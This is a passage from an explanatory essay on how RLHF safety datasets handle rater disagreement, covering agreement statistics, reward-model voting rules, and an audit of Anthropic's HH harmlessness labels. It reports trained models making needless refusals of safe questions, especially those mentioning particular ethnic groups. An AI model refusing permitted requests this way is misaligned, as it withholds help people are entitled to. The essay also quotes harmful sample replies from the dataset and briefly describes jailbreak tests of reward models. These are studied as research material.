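| A red-teamer and three reviewers | How successful an attack was, from 0 to 4 | Kappa of 0.32 |
| A red-teamer and three reviewers | Whether the attack scored at least 3 | Kappa of 0.49 |
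| The three reviewers only | Whether the attack scored at least 3 | Kappa of 0.55 |

### What the figures measure

Bai and colleagues called their 63% agreement rate poor by the standards of similar projects, since guessing would have produced 50%. Ouyang and colleagues thought their rates were quite high for such a complex task. Oddly, the raters OpenAI had screened for agreement with its researchers agreed with one another less often than the unscreened raters. The two groups may have judged material of different difficulty, but nothing in the figures suggests that screening made the raters more like-minded.

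The kappa scores come from the review in which Ganguli and colleagues had people sort 1,000 attacks by topic. Three reviewers also scored each attack on the scale that the red-teamer had used. Fleiss's kappa corrects their agreement for luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is how often two raters agree about an item, and $P_e$ is how often they would agree if all raters assigned scores at random in the same overall proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

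Suppose two reviewers each call 35% of attacks successful, which is about how often red-teamers reported success. They would agree on 0.35² + 0.65², or 54.5%, of attacks by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545), or 0.56. A kappa of 0.55 can therefore correspond to higher raw agreement than any percentage in the table.

The same percentage of agreement can also produce very different scores once corrected for chance. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025), raters agreed about 72% of the time on one kind of humanlike behaviour, almost exactly OpenAI's rate, but Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was only 0.249. The gap was even wider in *SQuARe* (2023), a dataset of sensitive questions, where all the annotators gave the same answer to one annotation question 98% of the time but alpha was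 0.13. Alpha can be this low because, when nearly every item gets the same label, annotators would agree almost every time by chance.

The number of rating options also affects the agreement score. Fleiss's kappa treats a 3 and a 4 as complete disagreement, just like a 0 and a 4. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) found that this lowered the score when raters often chose neighbouring values. This probably explains part of the rise in kappa from 0.32 to 0.49 when Ganguli and colleagues reduced five values to two.

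Converting all the figures to kappa would not make them comparable. If chance agreement is 50%, 63% becomes 0.26 and 77.3% becomes 0.55, but the first compares researchers with raters, and the second compares raters with each other, mostly on ordinary tasks unrelated to harm. The reviewers were judging whether an attack had worked. None of the six figures measures how often two of Anthropic's raters would have agreed about which of two answers was more harmful, which was the judgement used to train the model.

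In the review, agreement rose when the researchers left out the red-teamer's own score, so people who had designed an attack judged it somewhat differently from people who only read it. This is relevant to the HH harmlessness labels because they all came from the person who had designed the attack.

An average rate of agreement also doesn't show how disagreement was distributed. If OpenAI's raters split 84 to 16 on every comparison, two of them would agree 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16²). The rate would be the same if they were unanimous on 46% of comparisons and evenly divided on the other 54%. A model could learn a clear majority view on every comparison in the first case, but on fewer than half in the second. Distinguishing the two cases would require repeated labels for the same comparison.

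### How disagreement left the data

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly collected only one label per comparison. Ouyang and colleagues say they did this for most of their comparisons because of cost. They acknowledge that more labels could have revealed where raters disagreed, and therefore where a single model was unlikely to suit all of them. But they thought following the average preference might still be wrong. For example, if a text mainly affects a minority group, a developer may want to give more weight to raters from that group.

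In *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety test, ten people judged whether each item broke a written safety rule. For chatbot responses, individual judgements matched the dataset's label 72.6% of the time, while the majority's verdict matched it 82.7%. A language model had produced the dataset's labels, so these figures don't measure correctness. But they suggest that a vote gives steadier labels than one person does, and that individuals often disagree even when they have a specific rule to apply.

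Anthropic's data also did not show how unsure raters were, because the researchers discarded the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. The longer instructions for the helpfulness task told raters to choose a button near the middle if two answers were equally good or bad, so the discarded comparisons probably included many on which another rater would have chosen the other answer. The researchers drew the 320 comparisons behind the 63% figure from the same dataset, so that level of disagreement with raters remained even after they had removed the closest calls.

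Google had three people judge the safety of each LaMDA reply, compared with five who judged whether it was interesting. Thoppilan and colleagues reduced the three safety judgements by vote to a single score of 1 or 0, so a two-to-one verdict looked the same as a unanimous one. Only "no" answers counted in a reply's favour, so "maybe" had the same effect as "yes".

When DeepMind tested how often Sparrow broke its rules, Glaese and colleagues dropped the "unsure" ratings and reduced the rest of the five-point scale to "break" or "follow". They thought that some disagreement came from raters lacking knowledge or context, and some from ambiguous requirements. Dropping the unsure ratings treats both kinds of disagreement as missing data, although an ambiguous requirement is a problem with the rule.

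A developer can also remove disagreement before it reaches the dataset. *BeaverTails* (2023), a collection of safety labels, used a data-labelling company and accepted a batch only if agreement in the inspected part reached 90%. Over two months, agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. Part of the improvement came from splitting a confusing task into two stages. But annotators who know that a batch will fail below 90% also have a reason to learn what the inspectors want. The final percentage doesn't show how much of the improvement came from clearer thinking and how much from conforming to the inspectors' views.

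### Why Anthropic gave up the usual checks

Bai and colleagues describe the standard procedure for checking labels. Researchers carefully assign "golden" labels to a small set of items and mix these items into everyone's work. They also give some of the other items to several people, and score each person on how well their labels match the golden labels and one another's. This gives newer labellers an incentive to imitate experienced ones.

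This procedure requires that many people can judge the same fixed items. Anthropic's raters wrote their own conversations, so topic, writing quality and the model's ability all varied at once, which made the scores noisy. The researchers also replaced the models frequently, which changed what raters were comparing.

Agreement scores from peer review penalised raters who took on difficult subjects, so the researchers considered judging people by how well they reviewed others' conversations instead. These scores did not match well with the researchers' own spot-checks of the conversations each person had written, so they gave up on formal checks. They said they expected to find better methods in future and pointed out that they had got their results without formal checks.

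These reasons are all practical, and none implies that a dataset about harm should record public disagreement. But because the data wasn't filtered for agreement, it kept conflicting labels on similar comparisons, and the reward model had to fit them.

### What a reward model learns from divided raters

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not given to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, a careless moment, or their own reading of the instructions. They prove that a reward model trained in the usual way ranks answers by Borda score, or average win rate, even when raters are so divided that their choices do not fit the Bradley-Terry formula.

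Suppose the lock-picking question has three possible replies: a full answer, an answer with a warning, and a refusal. Sixty percent of the raters rank them in that order. The other 40% put the answer with a warning first, the refusal second, and the full answer last. The table shows how often raters prefer each reply to each of the others.

| Reply | Against full answer | Against answer with warning | Against refusal | Total |
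|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Answer with warning | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Refusal | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.4 |

The full answer beats both the answer with a warning and the refusal by 60 to 40, so it would win an ordinary series of pairwise elections. But the answer with a warning gets the highest reward, because everyone prefers it to the refusal and it therefore gets the most votes in total.

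This happens because training raises a reply's score when the reward model predicts fewer wins than the reply actually gets, and lowers it when the model predicts too many, until the predicted and actual totals match. With one score per reply, the model can match the totals but not every separate vote. In this case, if the refusal scores 0, the full answer scores about 1.24 and the answer with a warning about 1.55. From the gap between the last two scores, the model predicts that 58% of raters prefer the answer with a warning to the full answer, when only 40% do.

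A gap of 0.31 points can then be enough for reinforcement learning to make the model include the warning practically every time. That is the mathematical optimum if the drift penalty is as low as Anthropic's and the model starts out equally likely to give any of the three replies.

Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that raters compare all pairs equally often, that data is unlimited, and that the reward model can give any reply any score. The result depends heavily on the first assumption. If nobody had compared the warning with the refusal, the reward model would have learned only that 60% of raters prefer the full answer to each alternative, and would have scored the full answer highest.

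*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes a related problem with near-duplicates. If the language model wrote four almost identical full answers, one answer with a warning and one refusal, and raters split evenly between any two full answers, each full answer would now win 54% of its comparisons on average, and the answer with a warning would win 52%. A full answer would rank first although no rater had changed their mind. In Anthropic's project, the models wrote the answers and so determined which pairs raters saw. The choice of model therefore had some influence on which answers won when raters disagreed.

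Whether Borda gave a bad result in the original example is debatable. Nobody ranked the answer with a warning last, while 40% of raters ranked the full answer last. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* explains that the rule favours broadly acceptable replies over those with narrower but stronger support. Critics complain that this makes replies bland. A developer could reasonably want a compromise on a contested question, but the 60% would have reason to ask who decided that their majority would not count.

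Strength of feeling is a separate problem that Borda does not solve. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-advice chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. The majority gains a little convenience, while poorer students may lose their chance of affording college. The researchers proved that no method can reliably recover average benefit from such comparisons alone, because a mild preference and a strong one produce the same choice. The preference strengths that Anthropic collected but mostly ignored would have helped somewhat. However, the researchers also point out that counting intensity gives more power to people with extreme views.

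Raters can also gain under Borda by misreporting their preferences. In the lock-picking case, if slightly more than a fifth of all raters, all from the majority, falsely say they prefer the refusal to the answer with a warning, that answer's total drops below 1.2 and the full answer, which they like best, wins. This is unlikely to have distorted the 2022 data much, because each rater saw only a few of the possible answers and would have had to guess how others were choosing. It would matter more for a public panel whose members knew how their votes counted and cared about the result.

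Anthropic's researchers created a hidden context in the HH dataset. Raters chose the more helpful answer in one task and the more harmful one in the other, but a reward model trained on both sets of labels has no information about which task each label came from. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the consequences with jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher 52.4% of the time. One trained only on the harmlessness labels did so 3.7% of the time, but was no better than chance at recognising helpful answers. The model trained on both scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time.

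They also estimated how much of the variation in preferences came from hidden context, meaning information the reward model was not given. One version of their method estimated 11% for the helpfulness labels and 23% for the harmlessness labels, and another version also gave a higher estimate for harmlessness. This suggests that hidden context affected choices about harm more than choices about helpfulness. That context may have been the raters' values, but raters who answered inconsistently from one day to the next would produce the same pattern.

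### Other ways of combining labels

Taking a majority vote on each comparison before training changes the voting rule. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, the reward model then ranks answers by how many pairwise contests they win, known as the Copeland rule. In the lock-picking case, the full answer wins two contests, the answer with a warning wins one, and the refusal wins none, so the full answer gets the highest reward.

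Coyne describes two proposals that make explicit the choice of whose view counts. In jury learning, introduced by Gordon and colleagues in 2022, a system learns to predict how each individual rater would label an item. The developer specifies a jury, for example half women and half men, and uses the predicted verdict of people who fit that description. Ramesh and colleagues (2024) train a model with extra weight on whichever group it currently serves worst. Coyne reads jury learning as treating raters as an authority, because it takes into account who they are as well as what they chose. He leans towards the same reading of Ramesh and colleagues' method because they defend it in terms of equality.

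Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a distributional reward model, which gives each answer a range of scores instead of one. A wide range suggests that people disagree about the answer or were judging it by different standards. The developer can then have the chatbot avoid answers that score badly at the low end of the range. On the jailbreak test, a cautious version trained on both sets of HH labels scored the harmful answer higher 13.4% of the time, about half the rate of the ordinary reward model, and was only two percentage points worse at recognising helpful answers. Without the caution, the rate was 32.1%, so recording disagreement does not help unless the developer decides what to do about it. The test covered only reward models, not chatbots trained with them.

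Applied to the lock-picking case, the methods give different winners:

| Method | Reply with the highest reward | Whose view counts most |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | Answer with warning | Nobody's in particular; broad acceptability wins |
| Majority vote on each pair first | Full answer | The majority on each pair |
| Jury learning | Depends on the jury | Whoever the developer puts on the jury |
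| Distributional model, used cautiously | Answer with warning | People who rate an answer lowest |
| Protecting the worst-off group | Answer with warning | The group that the result serves worst |

The last two rows assume that the method has correctly identified the two camps and that each values its first, second and third choices at 2, 1 and 0. On that scale, the full answer is worth 0 to the 40% and the refusal is worth 0 to the 60%, while the answer with a warning is worth at least 1 to everyone.

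Each method still requires the developer, not the raters, to choose the jury, decide how cautious to be, or define the groups. Defining groups by race or gender would miss much of the disagreement about harm, since most of it occurs within such groups. Ouyang and colleagues suggested training separate models for groups with different values, but warned that a model made for one group could still affect everyone else.

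*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) matches common training methods to the voting rules they resemble, and notes that the standard ones, like the Borda count, can go against the majority. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports two other results. Hollender and Kraiczy showed in 2026 that weighting comparisons differently during training can make the reward model respect pairwise majorities, which would put the full answer first in the lock-picking case. Liu and colleagues showed in 2025 that as the number of raters grows, a cycle becomes almost certain, with majorities preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of scores can reproduce a cycle. But their result concerns preferences in general, and opinions about harm may be orderly enough to avoid cycles, as they are in the lock-picking case. Nash learning from human feedback uses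 no scores and trains the chatbot directly on how often people prefer one answer to another.

None of these methods can restore information that a developer never collected. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that identifying the kinds of raters in a mixed group requires rankings of at least three answers. An even split on every pair, for example, could come from two camps with opposite views or from raters who all choose at random. Anthropic collected only pairwise comparisons. OpenAI had rankings of four to nine answers from each InstructGPT rater, which might have shown whether its team contained distinct camps, but it broke the rankings into pairs to train the reward model.

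## What the harmlessness labels recorded

For Anthropic's harmlessness data, raters picked the more harmful of two answers. The published dataset lists the other answer as "chosen", though the rater did not necessarily approve of it. How much authority these labels have as moral judgements depends partly on what the chosen answers were like and whether raters had any settled opinion about them.

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read a random sample of about 4,200 of the roughly 42,000 chosen conversations. They first went through 400 to find the recurring kinds of reply, then sorted the whole sample into three categories. They did not dispute raters' ideas about which subjects were harmful. A reply only had to decline to go along with the rater's provocation or explain what was wrong with it to count as acceptable.

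| Category | What the model did | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Refused for safety reasons, or explained the harm and gave advice | 11.8% | Told a user who had called old people a burden that this sounded "a little unfair", and offered to talk about it |
| Unhelpful | Produced nonsense, repeated the question or failed to understand it | 44.5% | Answered a request for perverse words with an unfilled placeholder |
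| Harmful | Helped with the request, or expressed a harmful opinion about a group | 43.7% | Told a user who wanted to employ someone off the books where to buy a slave |

In one conversation from the harmful category, a user claims to be a detective with no leads and suggests pinning a murder on a homeless man who is already in jail. One answer proposes accusing the man of an earlier killing as well. The other asks whether the detective has "any homeless friends you can choose from". A rater judged the first more harmful, so the second counted as the harmless one.

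The percentages depend on the auditors' judgement. They did all the labelling themselves, and only one of them read each conversation. When they labelled 400 conversations a second time, the overall shares hardly changed, but the two readings matched about 70% of the time, for a kappa of 0.50 (Cohen's version, for two judges). For example, one annotator thought it harmful for the model to wish that Black Lives Matter were less confrontational, and another thought it acceptable.

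The harmful share of 43.7% may also be too high. Chehbouni and colleagues describe their categories as applying to conversations, and every earlier reply in a conversation is one the rater had picked as more harmful. If those replies influenced the auditors, the true share of harmful final answers was somewhat lower. Even so, the error would have to be very large for most final answers to have been acceptable.

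### From violent crime to alphabet soup

Chehbouni and colleagues also used a clustering algorithm to sort raters' provocations into ten groups by subject. The provocations ranged from questions about how to drug a stranger in a bar to one about what the model would write if it were eating alphabet soup. Nine groups covered racist language, theft, other illegal activities, harmful pranks, offensive language, sexual content, privacy, violence and drugs. The tenth consisted of messages that seemed unlikely to provoke anything, such as a question about whether time flows only forward.

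An opening message alone does not show what a rater considered harmful. The auditors take the question about spelling words in soup as a sign that some raters had a very mild idea of harm, but the rater was more likely trying to coax out a rude word. Anthropic had told raters to be creative and avoid obvious profanity.

Their complaint about severity is stronger. The labels did not record whether a comparison was about a rude word or a rape, and Anthropic gave both the same weight in training. Raters who thought one conversation mattered far more than another had no way to record that.

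The raters' choice of subjects also had an effect they may not have intended. The auditors searched both halves of the HH dataset for 50 words that describe people's identity. "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmlessness half, while "old", "young" and "American" appeared more often in the helpfulness half. A model trained on many conversations in which raters typed insults about Muslims as a test could learn to treat the word "Muslim" as a warning sign, even though the raters were not claiming that the word itself is harmful.

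### Treating the lesser evil as a model answer

Whether training reinforces a bad answer depends on the training method. A reward model learns only the gap between two answers' scores. It learns from the detective's conversation that the remark about homeless friends should score higher than the false accusation, but both can still score far below a refusal. A refusal's score depends on other comparisons, in which one answer was a refusal and raters picked the other as more harmful.

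Many developers start with imitation, training the model to reproduce the chosen answers word for word, as *RLTHF* (2025) does with the HH data. The penalty at this stage is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to the chosen answer. The rejected answer does not affect this penalty, so training reinforces the remark about homeless friends exactly as it would an excellent reply. If the audited sample is typical, the harmlessness half trains the model on almost four failures and almost four harmful replies for every acceptable answer.

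This problem mostly did not affect Anthropic's own 2022 models. Bai and colleagues steered them with sample conversations and then used reinforcement learning, without a stage that trained them to copy chosen answers. The objection therefore applies mainly to people who used the dataset later. By the time of the audit, researchers had cited the HH paper more than 1,000 times and trained over 200 models on the data. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) still calls the dataset a standard benchmark. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at 100 of the most relevant papers citing the project and found that fewer than half were about safety. Most used the dataset to compare training algorithms or cited the project as background.

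### What three small models learned

To see what models learn from the data, Chehbouni and colleagues trained GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B on it. They chose these old, small models because none had been through much safety training, so any new caution should come from the HH data. They trained three versions of each model: one on the helpfulness half alone, one on the full dataset, and one on the full dataset minus every conversation whose prompt contained any of the 50 identity terms. They first trained each version to imitate the chosen answers, then used direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of answers without a separate reward model.

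The researchers tested the models on XSTest, which has 250 safe questions that resemble dangerous ones and 200 unsafe ones. They collected 25 replies to each question and counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry".

| Model | Training data | Refusals of safe questions | Refusals of unsafe questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
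| | Full dataset | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| | Identity terms removed | 23.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| | Full dataset | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| | Identity terms removed | 17.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| | Full dataset | 26.0% | 62.5% |
| | Identity terms removed | 21.4% | 59.3% |

The harm labels made the models more cautious, and the models refused unsafe questions more often than safe ones. But part of this caution was confusion. When asked how to terminate a contract, the Pythia model trained on the full dataset replied that it did not understand and asked the user to rephrase, while the version trained only on helpfulness data answered the question. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of replies from the GPT-2 model trained on the full dataset, compared with 0.1% for the helpfulness-only version. The researchers attribute this to the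 many failed answers among the chosen ones. That is plausible, but they did not test it by training a model without the failed answers.

Anthropic's researchers had already reported that their models were evasive and blamed the way they collected the data. The audit also found that needless refusals were more common for some groups than for others. The auditors took 25 safe and 25 unsafe questions about discrimination and inserted each of the 50 identity terms in turn, keeping the rest of the wording the same. The fully trained GPT-2 refused 92% of the safe questions that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 30% of those with "young" and 20% of those with "older".

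Conversations with identity terms made up only about 4% of the training data, but removing them reduced needless refusals for almost every term. This suggests that the models had linked some groups with harm. On XSTest, however, the filtered GPT-2 also refused fewer unsafe questions, and the filtered Pythia refused slightly more of the safe ones, so the filter had other effects too. Larger models may also make finer distinctions. Bai and colleagues found that bigger reward models handled helpfulness and harm together much better than small ones. The figures for these three models show what models can learn from the data, but they are a poor guide to how often a modern chatbot would make the same mistakes.

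A refusal to talk about African Americans is hard to describe as the raters' moral view. Some raters probably used racist prompts because they thought racism was harmful.

### Holding an opinion, forming one and having none

The audit examines the answers raters had to choose between. Ghafouri and colleagues ask whether raters have opinions to report at all. They draw on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study in which the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart.

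The same label can come from a non-attitude, a constructed preference or a genuine preference. A non-attitude is survey researchers' term for an answer from someone with no opinion. A constructed preference is an opinion formed on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. A genuine preference stays much the same over time and across different wordings. In the lock-picking case, a rater with no opinion might pick whichever answer is on the left. A rater constructing a preference might think of burglars because the user mentions a neighbour's door, but would have thought of a stranded tenant if the user had mentioned a landlord. A rater with a genuine preference would choose the same answer in both versions.

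Telling them apart requires asking the same person more than once. The HH dataset does not allow this test, so Ghafouri and colleagues used the scores in two newer datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms.

Researchers found 44 cases in PRISM in which a person gave identical replies from the same chatbot scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One participant gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, mostly about greetings and simple facts, and 14 as constructed preferences. They had selected the cases for their inconsistency, so the proportions do not show how common either problem is.

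PluriHarms compared people's harm scores for three pairs of requests that it treated as equivalent apart from wording. A person's two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safeguards a score of 100 and a reworded version 0. But the first version also scored 15 points higher on average and specifically mentions ignoring alarms, so some raters may have seen a real difference.

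Ghafouri and colleagues' best-known result uses a broader measure. They sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each rater and theme:

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{expected variance in random sets of that rater's scores}}$$

If a rater's scores for privacy requests have a variance of 200, and random sets of the same number of scores from that rater have an average variance of 800, the inconsistency is 0.25. A value near 1 means the theme made little difference to how widely the scores varied.

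The researchers then simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five raters for each request and taking the majority verdict on whether its harm score was above 50. They report that filtering out the less consistent raters reverses the verdict on 18.6% of requests and shifts average ratings by more than 13 points out of 100.

In the detailed analysis, 13.19 points is the gap between the more consistent half of raters and the less consistent half, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much, or six to seven points. The appendix also reports 17 reversed verdicts when only the more consistent raters judged, and 11 when only the less consistent ones did. Seventeen is about 11% of PluriHarms's 150 requests, so the 18.6% figure presumably uses a smaller set of requests or counts both kinds of reversal.

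The measure itself has a more serious problem, because it treats varied scores within a theme as inconsistency, and PluriHarms deliberately includes mild and severe requests on the same subject. Someone who gives 5 to a question about how a lock works, 50 to one about opening it with household items, and 95 to one about breaking into a house silently has drawn careful distinctions, but looks less consistent than someone who gives 90 to anything involving locks. This might also explain why "consistent" raters gave higher harm scores, since some may have condemned whole subjects. Ghafouri and colleagues instead interpret the pattern as a sign that unstable judgements tend to be more permissive.

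The evidence from identical and reworded items is more convincing, but it still comes from scores on a scale. Anthropic's raters compared two answers side by side, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such choices probably reflect stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. The audit suggests that the two answers in harm comparisons often meant much the same thing, so neither was clearly better. Anthropic discarded the weakest preferences, which would have removed some of these cases, but only those where raters reported being nearly indifferent.

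### What noisy labels can still teach

A reward model does not need every label to reflect a considered opinion. Suppose that 90% of raters would prefer the refusal in the lock-picking case after careful thought, but each rater accidentally picks the response they like less one time in five. The refusal's share of the labels falls to 74% (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), and the best-fitting gap between the two scores shrinks from 2.20 to 1.05 points. With enough labels, the reward model will still learn to rank the refusal first.

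Anthropic's results show that its raters' choices followed a pattern a model could learn. A later reward model from Bai and colleagues predicted 74% of raters' choices on unseen comparisons from the first phase of the project, about half of which concerned harm. A model can do no better than 50% on random choices, so at most 52% of the choices could have been random, and only if the model predicted all the rest correctly.

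The result on a separate test is more impressive. An earlier reward model, trained without the data from the project's final phase, scored 86% against a human average of 75%. Chehbouni and colleagues applied their three categories to the harm questions in that test and found 62% of the conversations acceptable, compared with 12% in the training data. So the earlier model did well on a test with much better answers than most of those it was trained to prefer. However, only 58 of the test's 221 comparisons were about harm. The model's three most confident errors were failures of honesty. In one, it strongly preferred a fluent but subtly wrong account of how Americans elect a president to an admission of ignorance.

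Averaging also seems to have removed some of the raters' mistakes. Bai and colleagues' largest reward model agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the raters did. In the study by Buyl and colleagues, reward models trained on the labels went against a consensus of principles about 22% of the time, compared with 28.9% for the raters. The audit's own experiments offer some support too. When GPT-2 had 25 attempts at continuing a toxic passage, the chance of at least one toxic result fell from 54% with helpfulness data alone to 16% with the full dataset.

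When the alternative was an abusive reply, raters repeatedly and sensibly preferred a confused one. More labels of this kind would train a model to be confused more reliably. Adding raters would not correct this, because averaging only cancels out errors that differ from rater to rater.

The reply therefore defends the labels as evidence. In Coyne's terms, a developer can learn from raters that abuse is worse than nonsense, even if many individual labels are careless. Authority requires something else, though not necessarily firm opinions, since elections count the votes of people who decide in the polling booth. The greater difficulty is that Anthropic asked raters which of two answers was worse, then used their choices to decide how a chatbot should behave. A rater who marked one answer as worse did not necessarily find the other acceptable.

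BeaverTails, a later safety dataset, avoided some of this by having annotators mark each answer as safe or unsafe before ranking the pair. Chehbouni and colleagues report that the annotators judged 45% of the preferred answers harmful. Anyone training a model on that data can see which answers the annotators merely found less bad and leave them out.
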